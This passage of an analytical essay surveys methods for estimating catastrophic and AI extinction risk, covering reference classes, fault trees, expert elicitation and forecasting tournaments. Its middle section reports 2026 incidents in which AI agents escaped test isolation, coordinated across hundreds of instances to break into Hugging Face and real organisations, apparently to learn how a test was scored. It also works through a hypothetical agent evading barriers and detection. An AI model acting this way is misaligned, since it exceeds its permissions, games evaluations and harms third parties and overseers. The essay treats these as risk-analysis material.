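The highest average, more than a thousand times the lowest, comes from an old analogy in which humans might one day depend on AI as gorillas now depend on humans. One study estimates that 50 per cent of large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no case of one driving another species to extinction. Averaging over all eight species of great ape lowers the figure to 6.25 per cent, and averaging over about 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.11 per cent. Choosing between these figures requires deciding whether superhuman AI would be more like a human or more like an average primate, which is close to the question the figures were meant to answer.

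Inventions pose another problem. None has caused human extinction, so the measured rate is zero, but nobody should conclude that the next invention is perfectly safe. Freitas-Groff uses a standard correction, which treats the record as if it contained an extra half of an extinction and an extra half of a survival. After n inventions and k extinctions, the estimate is

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1).

One estimate of the chance of extinction per invention divides one half by the number of threatening inventions so far plus one. With no extinctions in 10 inventions, this gives 4.5 per cent, and with none in 80, it gives 0.6 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many past inventions the analyst counts as threatening, and the one half is an assumption. The record alone can only rule out high rates. If each of 10 inventions had carried a 37 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would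 have had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving them all.

The result also depends on how an analyst combines the estimates. Suppose one class gives 1 in 10 and another gives 1 in 100,000. Their ordinary average is about 5 per cent, because the larger number dominates. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.1 per cent. For newly intelligent species, Freitas-Groff gets an ordinary average of 6.7 per cent but a geometric mean of about 0.5 per cent.

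The estimated probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The averages range from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. Freitas-Groff measures the risk over the first fifty years of superhuman AI, so the figure for 2070 should be lower for anyone who expects it to arrive late or never. By the same method, AI's expected share of the world's resources is between 5 and 60 per cent. These comparisons suggest that humans are more likely to lose some control to AI than to die out because of it.

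Critics call the method "reference-class tennis" because each side proposes the class that favours its view and the dispute is never settled. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. The second reply is stronger. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent can find out that they disagree about the comparison with humans and other animals, and argue about that. But the combined estimate depends so much on the weights, which Freitas-Groff chose partly by intuition, that it adds little to the separate estimates.

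### From small events to large ones

If large events are too rare to count, there may be plenty of small ones. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that anyone can extrapolate in this way for AI, but they explain why it works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can see how the frequency falls as the energy rises. A common form for such a relation is a *power law*,

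N(E) = N₁ × E^(−b),

where N(E) is the number of impacts a year with energy E or more, N₁ is the number with at least one unit of energy, and b measures how fast impacts become rarer. To use invented figures, suppose an impact of at least one unit happens once a year and b is 0.9. An impact a million times as powerful then happens about once in 250,000 years. If b is 1, it happens once in a million years.

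Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. So the estimate combines a long record of small events with a theory that connects them to large ones. This is easier because gravity acts on small and large asteroids in the same way, and because studying asteroids doesn't change how they move.

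The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows how unreliable an estimate can be when there is a record but no such theory. Researchers had listed more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found that the death tolls followed a power law. titotal extended the power-law line to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause human extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude, from single deaths to thousands, and the line has to extend another seven. If it curved slightly downward, the result could be a thousand times smaller. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the fifty years, and over seven orders of magnitude a change of 0.5 in the exponent alters the result about 3,000-fold.

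Even the risk from asteroids can't be estimated from physics alone. An astronomer can estimate how often a very large asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, but as titotal points out, nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that humanity would deflect one.

titotal thinks this method fails for AI because too few people have died in AI accidents to establish a trend. In 2026, however, AI companies began to report accidents of another kind, in which their *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, reached outside computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700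 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that began in April.

An analyst could not extrapolate from these incidents as one can from the small impacts in the asteroid record, although the two look similar. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there were, or how many test runs passed without one. Anthropic's incidents came to light months after the first of those tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that followed a workshop with 22 experts, warns that developers may report successes more readily than failures, and that near misses are poorly documented.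 It is also unclear what to count, since 700 agents that joined one attack could count as 700 events or one. Even a complete list would leave a wide margin of error, because five incidents in six months would be compatible with an underlying rate of about two to twelve per six months.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows whether an AI takeover would be a bigger version of a break-in at Hugging Face, in the way that an asteroid that causes a catastrophe is a bigger version of one that does not. A takeover might require agents with lasting goals of their own, rather than agents trying to get a better test score. The models that cause the incidents are also changing. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack, by tampering with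 software that others rely on. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. An estimate based on the older model would have been too low for the newer one by a factor of nearly five.

The incidents still provide considerable evidence about one early step towards a possible catastrophe, but very little about the later ones. Before 2026, someone could reasonably doubt that agents would break into real systems uninvited, or that hundreds of them would cooperate in doing so. Both have now happened, although under test conditions and with limited damage.

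### Splitting an accident into steps

*Probabilistic risk assessment* uses this kind of partial evidence. It splits an accident into component events, estimates the probability of each and combines the estimates. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large study of this type was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure at a nuclear power plant. Few plants had ever had a serious accident, but engineers had plenty of experience with failed pumps and valves.

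A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works backwards. Suppose a hospital loses all power only if the public grid fails and its own generator fails too. The generator fails if it has no fuel or if the engine does not start. The tree joins these events with AND and OR. If the events are independent, the rules are

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).

If the fuel is missing 2 per cent of the time and the engine fails to start 3 per cent of the time, the generator fails with a probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9 per cent. If the grid has a 10 per cent chance of failing this year, the chance of a blackout is about 0.5 per cent. The tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that would cause a blackout, which engineers call *minimal cut sets*. Here they are a grid failure with no fuel and a grid failure with an engine that doesn't start.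 The estimate would be far too low if a flood could both take down the grid and soak the engine.

An *event tree* starts with a first event and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard can hold or fail. Take an invented disaster in which an AI agent attacks computer systems. For a given year, an analyst estimates that

1. an agent tries to do something its operators forbid (50 per cent),
2. it gets past the barriers that isolate it (20 per cent),
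3. it avoids detection for long enough to act (20 per cent), and
4. it disables systems on which many lives depend (20 per cent).

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 per cent, or 1 in 250. The multiplication is correct only if each number is the probability of that step *given that all the earlier steps have happened*.

Suppose the analyst estimated each step on its own, without knowing how good the agent is at hacking. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is highly skilled. A skilled agent gets through each of the last three steps 80 per cent of the time, and an unskilled one only 5 per cent of the time. Taken alone, each of these steps still has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20 per cent, exactly as before. The probability of getting through all three, however, is

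0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 10.25 per cent,

where the simple multiplication gave 0.8 per cent. The chance of disaster rises from 0.4 to 5.1 per cent, almost thirteen times as high, although every step taken alone is as likely as it was. The reason is that an agent that gets past the barriers is probably a skilled one, so it will probably get through the next step too.

titotal gives a real example. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2 per cent. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 per cent. Trump won, and one likely reason for the error is that a candidate who survives the early stages has strengths that help in the later ones. Steps can also work against each other. If a clumsy break-in alerts the defenders, getting past the barriers makes the next step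 harder, and simple multiplication overestimates the risk.

Dependence between quantities is hard to model because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 quantities form 10 pairs and 10 quantities form 45. Most current AI risk models therefore assume independence. The researchers think this assumption is seldom justified, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

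Leaving out a route to disaster can matter as much. Suppose the analyst forgot that an operator might give the agent all the access it needs, so that it need not break out or hide. If disaster by this route has a probability of 1 per cent, the total becomes 1 − 0.996 × 0.99, or about 1.4 per cent, more than three times the original 0.4 per cent. Jackson and colleagues therefore say that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. That is true if the estimates for the listed routes are sound. But an analyst can also forget a safeguard. An automatic cut-off that stops half of all attacks would halve the original figure to 0.2 per cent.

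Errors in the individual numbers also compound. If each of the four probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of 3, their product could be off by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical error would be closer to a factor of 9, which is still large.

Someone could also draw this kind of tree for Baum's route from moderate warming to a global catastrophe. Those steps are correlated too, because a country with a weak government is more likely both to suffer a food shortage and to end up in a war.

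### Risk models for AI

Researchers have been drawing such trees for AI for about a decade. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presented an early one. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) thought fault and event trees might be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve politics and economics as well as failing components. There is also no list of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, whereas engineers can usually write one for a pump. Jackson and colleagues add that such a system's failures can be hard to recognise even when they occur.

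Much of what AI companies publish as risk assessment consists of tests of what an AI model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that test scores are inputs to a risk model, not its result. A regulator can infer from a high score on a hacking test that the AI model could help an attacker, but needs other evidence to estimate how many attackers there are, whom they would target and how much damage they would do.

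*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of missing routes. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors go through a catalogue of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from a few well-known scenarios. For each entry they ask what harm could follow if the system is good at the task or bad at it. They trace paths forwards from the system to the harm, and backwards from the harm to whatever would make it possible. They then place each risk in a band instead of giving it an exact probability, and write down the assumptions behind it. A catalogue makes it harder to overlook something by accident, though it can only contain categories that somebody has thought of.

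Two other proposals aim at actual numbers. In the first, by Murray and colleagues (2025), analysts select representative scenarios and estimate how often each begins, how likely it is to run to completion and how much harm it does. A companion study applies this to cyber attacks. In simplified form,

expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

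In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 2 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each success causes $5 million of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 150 and the chance of success to 2 per cent, the expected damage rises to $30 million, and AI's contribution is $20 million. Analysts take the baseline from historical data where they can. To estimate the increase, they ask experts, or language models that simulate experts, what a given test score implies for each quantity. Each answer is a range, and a computer draws thousands of random values from the ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

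The second proposal, by Jackson and other colleagues, uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect variables to those they influence. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. The hacking example above is a very small Bayesian network, in which the agent's skill points to each of the last three steps. The probabilities can also be updated with evidence. When the agent gets past the barriers, the probability that it is skilled rises from 20 to 80 per cent, and the probability that it will avoid detection rises from 20 to 65 per cent. The network accounts for correlation directly, but its tables can become very large. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rows, and few of those rows would have any data. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot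 easily represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

The scenario method gives more detail about how an attack unfolds, which helps a company find the step where a safeguard would do the most good. The network suits a regulator who wants to know whether a system has crossed a limit. Jackson and colleagues recommend running several models and comparing them, since two models could give different estimates of the total damage but rank the same safeguard first. Their report is not an independent review, because some of them worked on both proposals and on Wisakanto's method. But they acknowledge the main weakness, which is that nobody can check these models against AI catastrophes the way an insurer can check a flood model against past floods. The models are meant to help prevent the events that would supply that data. Researchers can still check single steps, for instance by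 running a trial to measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI system than without one.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on scenarios that nobody has written down yet. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, only imagined, or never imagined. It proposes that one team write a detailed story of a catastrophe and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost. An agency would then publish the results, and the process would repeat, each time moving one more event from the unimagined to the imagined.

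The idea comes from a US government programme that asks insurers about invented terrorist attacks. In one, a car bomb made with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the description gives the street corner, the time and the wind direction.

Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst underestimates expected costs by not speculating. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year and costs ξ on average, its expected yearly cost is λξ. An analyst who casually notices only a fraction π of such imagined risks underestimates the cost by (1 − π)λξ. With one event in 200 years, a cost of $40 billion and π = 0.25, the analyst underestimates the cost by $150 million a year.

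This method is only as reliable as the underwriters' estimates of λ and ξ. Carpenter and colleagues admit that there is no "reality check" on an imagined catastrophe. Their basic calculation assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, but if underwriters consistently exaggerate, each new story adds to the error in the total. The Atlanta exercise is a limited precedent because insurers estimated their losses if the bomb went off, not the probability that it would. Insurers know what buildings cost, but the probability is harder to estimate, and a detailed story can make it harder still. A bomb on a particular corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is almost impossible, so underwriters have to decide how many similar attacks the story represents, without counting the same attack under two stories.

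### No class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting method can produce a probability of extinction from AI that a government should act on. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by arguing from past cases or from a theory, and otherwise can only ask people to trust a personal judgement. They think that AI extinction has neither past cases nor a theory to argue from.

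Narayanan and Kapoor place predictions from past cases on a spectrum of reliability. Past coin tosses are a very good guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate of car accidents might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it includes, which is accurate enough for business. Political events are harder to predict, but forecasters who asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Human extinction caused by AI is much harder still, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that we can learn nothing from extinct animals or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

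Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate an argument from theory with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes works out that a suspect is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and deduces that he has a two-thirds chance of catching him that night. He needs no past cases, but he must be right about what the suspect is doing. There is no comparable theory for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts based on the computing power of the human brain much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. Even if those forecasts were right, they would only help predict when human-level AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

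Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI extinction has no reference class of past cases, but they also say that this lack is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct class. If so, AI extinction does have reference classes, but bad ones, which partly answers their objection. Estimates based on them would be poor rather than impossible. The current range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, is still too wide for many decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better evidence could in principle improve the estimates, although they don't expect it to.

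A reader who commented on the essay fairly objected that this uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom, because a democratic government has to justify its restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. That may be right, but it is a view about what governments owe their citizens, and someone could accept it and still think that extinction is quite likely.

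Another reader pointed out that AI risk has no clear baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is what happens if nobody does anything, and climate scientists can describe a world without climate policy reasonably well. But AI companies try to make their systems obey instructions anyway, because customers won't buy a product that doesn't, so it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean. An analyst can still compare two definite policies, such as releasing a model with and without a certain safeguard, as the scenario method already does, so the reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But a single "probability of extinction from AI" is very hard to interpret without stated assumptions about what companies and governments will do.

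The newer risk models answer part of the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that forecasters give numbers without showing how they reached them. A fault tree or a network shows every assumption, so a sceptic can point to the step that looks wrong and see how much changing it affects the result. For cyber attacks, the models also have a reference class, because criminals were attacking computers long before they had AI. Security researchers share a catalogue of the steps that attackers take, and Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

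The models are much less useful for the question that Narayanan and Kapoor asked. Those that include numbers mostly estimate the damage that people do with the help of AI, not the chance that humans lose control of it and die out. An analyst can draw a tree for loss of control, and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for its first branches. The later branches have no past cases or accepted theory to draw on, so the analyst has to fill them in by asking experts what they think.

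## How far can expert judgement be trusted when evidence is thin?

*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for asking specialists for numerical estimates. Its most demanding version includes a test of whether a specialist's estimates deserve any weight.

### Testing the experts

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, developed that version. He treats the claim that an expert's probabilities are accurate as a hypothesis that data can refute.

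The organisers usually recruit at least six specialists, and gain little by recruiting more than twenty. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for every unknown quantity, judging that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of being below the low value and a 5 per cent chance of being above the high one. The experts do the same for *calibration questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. One panel on ice sheets, for example, had to estimate how much ice Iceland's glaciers had gained or lost in a particular year.

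If an expert judges their own uncertainty well, about 5 per cent of the true answers will fall below the low values, 45 per cent between low and middle, 45 per cent between middle and high, and 5 per cent above the high values. To score the expert's accuracy, the organisers calculate

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and pᵢ is the ideal share. They then work out how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, and that probability is the score. Suppose there are 16 questions. An expert whose answers fall 1, 7, 7 and 1 across the intervals scores about 0.99. If they fall 4, 4, 4 and 4, half the answers lie outside ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of them, and the score is about 0.001.

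A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an accurate expert who gives very wide ones is little help. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. With this cut-off, experts can maximise their expected weight in the long run only by saying what they believe.

The organisers then average the experts' whole probability distributions, which keeps each expert's range as a possibility. If they averaged the ends of the ranges instead, one expert's 0–10 centimetres and another's 90–100 would become 45–55, which neither expert thinks likely.

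### Twenty-two experts on ice

The ice sheets suit this method because so much depends on processes that the models represent poorly. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, report on two workshops they held in early 2018, one in Washington and one near London. They chose 22 active researchers, mainly by their recent publications. Another nine were invited but could not or did not want to come.

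The experts discussed the questions but answered them privately. They estimated snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, at 2°C and 5°C of warming. Fixing the temperatures kept their opinions about climate sensitivity out of the answers. They also estimated how likely one extreme would be if another occurred. For example, if the flow of ice from Greenland exceeds an expert's 95th percentile, melting there may well be extreme too, just as the steps of the AI attack tended to succeed together.

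All 22 participants were specialists, yet their accuracy scores on the 16 calibration questions differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Only eight passed the cut-off of 0.01. A cut-off chosen to give the best combined score would have left two participants, but Bamber and colleagues kept all eight so that both workshops were represented.

With 5°C of warming, the experts' weighted judgements gave a median of 0.51 metres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100, and a 5 per cent chance of more than 1.78 metres. Adding other causes, such as the expansion of warmer water, brought the median total to 1.11 metres, with a 17 per cent chance of more than 1.74 metres and a 5 per cent chance of more than 2.38 metres. This puts the chance of exceeding 2 metres between 5 and 17 per cent. With 2°C of warming, the median total was 0.69 metres.

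These figures are much higher than those from most *process models*, which calculate how the ice moves and melts. The IPCC's 2013 report put the ice sheets' likely contribution under high emissions at 6–35 centimetres. After Bamber and colleagues adjusted their results to match the IPCC's scenario, the top of their likely range was 94 centimetres. The models' results also differ from one another. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* describes an Antarctic model whose 90 per cent range for 2100 runs from about zero to 29 centimetres. It compares this with a 2016 model that includes collapsing ice cliffs and gives an average of 64 or 105 centimetres, depending on which estimate of ancient sea levels the modellers tried to match.

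The experts' estimates for Antarctica lay between the results of models with and without cliff collapse, and their medians were closer to the models without it. The workshops showed how much belief informed people gave to two kinds of model that nobody could yet test against each other. This is useful to someone who has to decide the height of a sea wall, but it is not new evidence about ice. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the 83rd percentile of the high-end case in the IPCC's 2021 report as 1.61 metres, close to the experts' 1.74. But the IPCC drew partly on this elicitation, so the agreement is not independent support.

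The method of combining experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. In a pilot study with nine experts and 3°C of warming, equal weights gave an average of about 62 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets. Cooke's weights, which kept only two of the nine experts, gave about 34. When analysts calculate Cooke's weights from some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest, the weighted combination usually beats the equal one. This is good evidence that some experts judge their own uncertainty better than others. It is weaker evidence that the weights improve forecasts for 2100, since a glaciologist who judges their uncertainty about Iceland well may still be wrong about whether Antarctic cliffs will collapse.

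### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of human extinction are harder still to test. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and there are few good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a different design in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Roughly half of the 169 participants were specialists, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

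Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so the tournament's organisers paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This works if thinking harder brings everyone closer to the truth, because the truth is then the best guess about what other careful people will say. Narayanan and Kapoor object that when there is little evidence to think about, participants may do better by guessing which answers are popular. Future participants could start from the tournament's median forecasts, which are now public.

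The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter said 12 per cent or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

These numbers are dated, since the tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, but the split persisted. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Both groups looked for the events before 2030 that would most change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that much of the disagreement came from differences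 in worldview that went beyond AI.

### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the forecasters' clearest error was about AI. The probabilities both groups gave to the actual outcomes show that they had expected slower progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
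|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the specialists both overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.6 million from the specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group expected.

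Narayanan and Kapoor had advised users of such forecasts to prefer the superforecasters, because training in forecasting usually matters more than knowledge of the subject. The AI results are some evidence against this, but the four AI questions were about the same trend, so they provide little more evidence than one question would. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

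The correlations between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero. So if the Institute had weighted participants by accuracy, as Cooke does, its estimates of extinction risk would probably have changed very little, whereas in the ice-sheet pilot the weights almost halved the result. Perhaps 38 questions were too few to show a connection. Or knowing how fast test scores will rise may be little help in judging whether AI will kill anyone.

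*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Institute's standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. Its members have also underestimated progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that this meant 5 problems out of 15, and that older models had together already solved 3, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

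A few months later, an AI system nearly overtook the panel's forecast again. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest programming task that an AI system would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Some forecasters also err in the other direction. One who published the results on Planned Obsolescence had been somewhat too optimistic about AI's test scores for 2025, though much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

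Some panel members have changed their views. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers that the same people gave nine months apart about how much AI will matter by 2040. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose by 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The median expert also gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the middle date if that happens. Under the strict definition used, AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast is also about what panel members will say, which may differ from whether AGI exists.

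The panel is less worried about catastrophe than many people who work in AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that its members forecast the chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, both from any source and from AI directly. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' figures for an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The same panel has repeatedly underestimated AI's abilities, which may be a reason to raise these figures, but its record doesn't show by how much, because no forecast that has come due tests its members' beliefs about how AI's abilities lead to harm.

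AI forecasting may soon make all this cheaper. The same report introduces a dashboard on which language models estimate catastrophic risks, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that specialised AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions. It is still unknown how far this skill carries over to unusual questions, for either AI systems or people.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

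Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 per cent and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if A has the better record, we should not trust A more on this question, because consistently exaggerating rare risks barely affects a forecaster's record.

They use the *logarithmic score*, which is ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of 80 per cent scores −0.22, and one of 10 per cent scores −2.30. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1 per cent, in which case G reports 1 per cent. They ask how many forecasts each must make before there is a 95 per cent chance that F, who is better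 by construction, has the higher score.

If G's minimum is ε, only a fraction ε of events have a true probability below it, and F's expected advantage on those events is about ε/4. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast when ε is 0.01. Luck has a much larger effect, since Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1. After N forecasts, luck moves the average score by about √(0.1/N), which becomes small compared with F's advantage only when N is of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. With the *Brier score*, which uses squared errors, the number is about a trillion.

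The calculation is sound, but two of its assumptions make G's habit unusually hard to detect. The first is that F and G predict different events, so much of the difference in their scores comes from which events each happened to get. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1 per cent, and most of the luck cancels out. By the same reasoning, detecting the habit would then take roughly 100,000 forecasts, whichever score is used. The second assumption is that the probabilities are evenly spread, so only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. If every question concerned a rare event, about 1,000 shared questions would be enough.

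G also exaggerates only mildly, typically saying 1 per cent when the true chance is about half that. Forecaster A's mistake, if it is one, is much larger and so easier to find. If A gave each of 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance and was right, the probability that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If none did happen, that would be fairly good evidence that A exaggerates. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of rare risks "empirically undetectable".

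Their conclusion about extinction still holds, but for a different reason. Nobody can ask 300 independent questions about human extinction, so the questions would have to cover other events, such as dam failures and bank collapses. Someone who judges those well may judge AI badly. This is the same problem of a missing reference class, and a better scoring rule would not solve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it seems safer to report the high end of one's range. But someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 per cent, which is the correct probability for a person with those beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the people who forecast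 AI risk are unusually worried to begin with. This is more persuasive, since there are few results to correct such a bias. People whose careers depend on AI being safe could be biased in the opposite direction.

### The case for stating a number

Molly Hickman, who helped to analyse the tournament's data and later worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that numbers are worth having even for unique events. People who refuse to give a probability still call a risk "negligible" or "not urgent", and readers interpret such words very differently. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified the superforecasters, says in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent, and that eminent experts like such phrases because nobody can prove them wrong.

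Putting numbers on their estimates also helps people find out why they disagree. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10 per cent. They then consider a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives this a 1 per cent chance and would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80 per cent chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2 per cent, because they already expected such an attack.

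The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the total they started with. Hickman does not mention this, but it strengthens the argument, because nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if the person had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would worry them more.

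Hickman also values the way forecasts change. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45 per cent in late January and jumped to 70 per cent on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. This makes forecasting look good, but it is a weak precedent for predicting AI extinction, because troops were gathering at a border, wars have happened before, and everyone knew within weeks who had been right.

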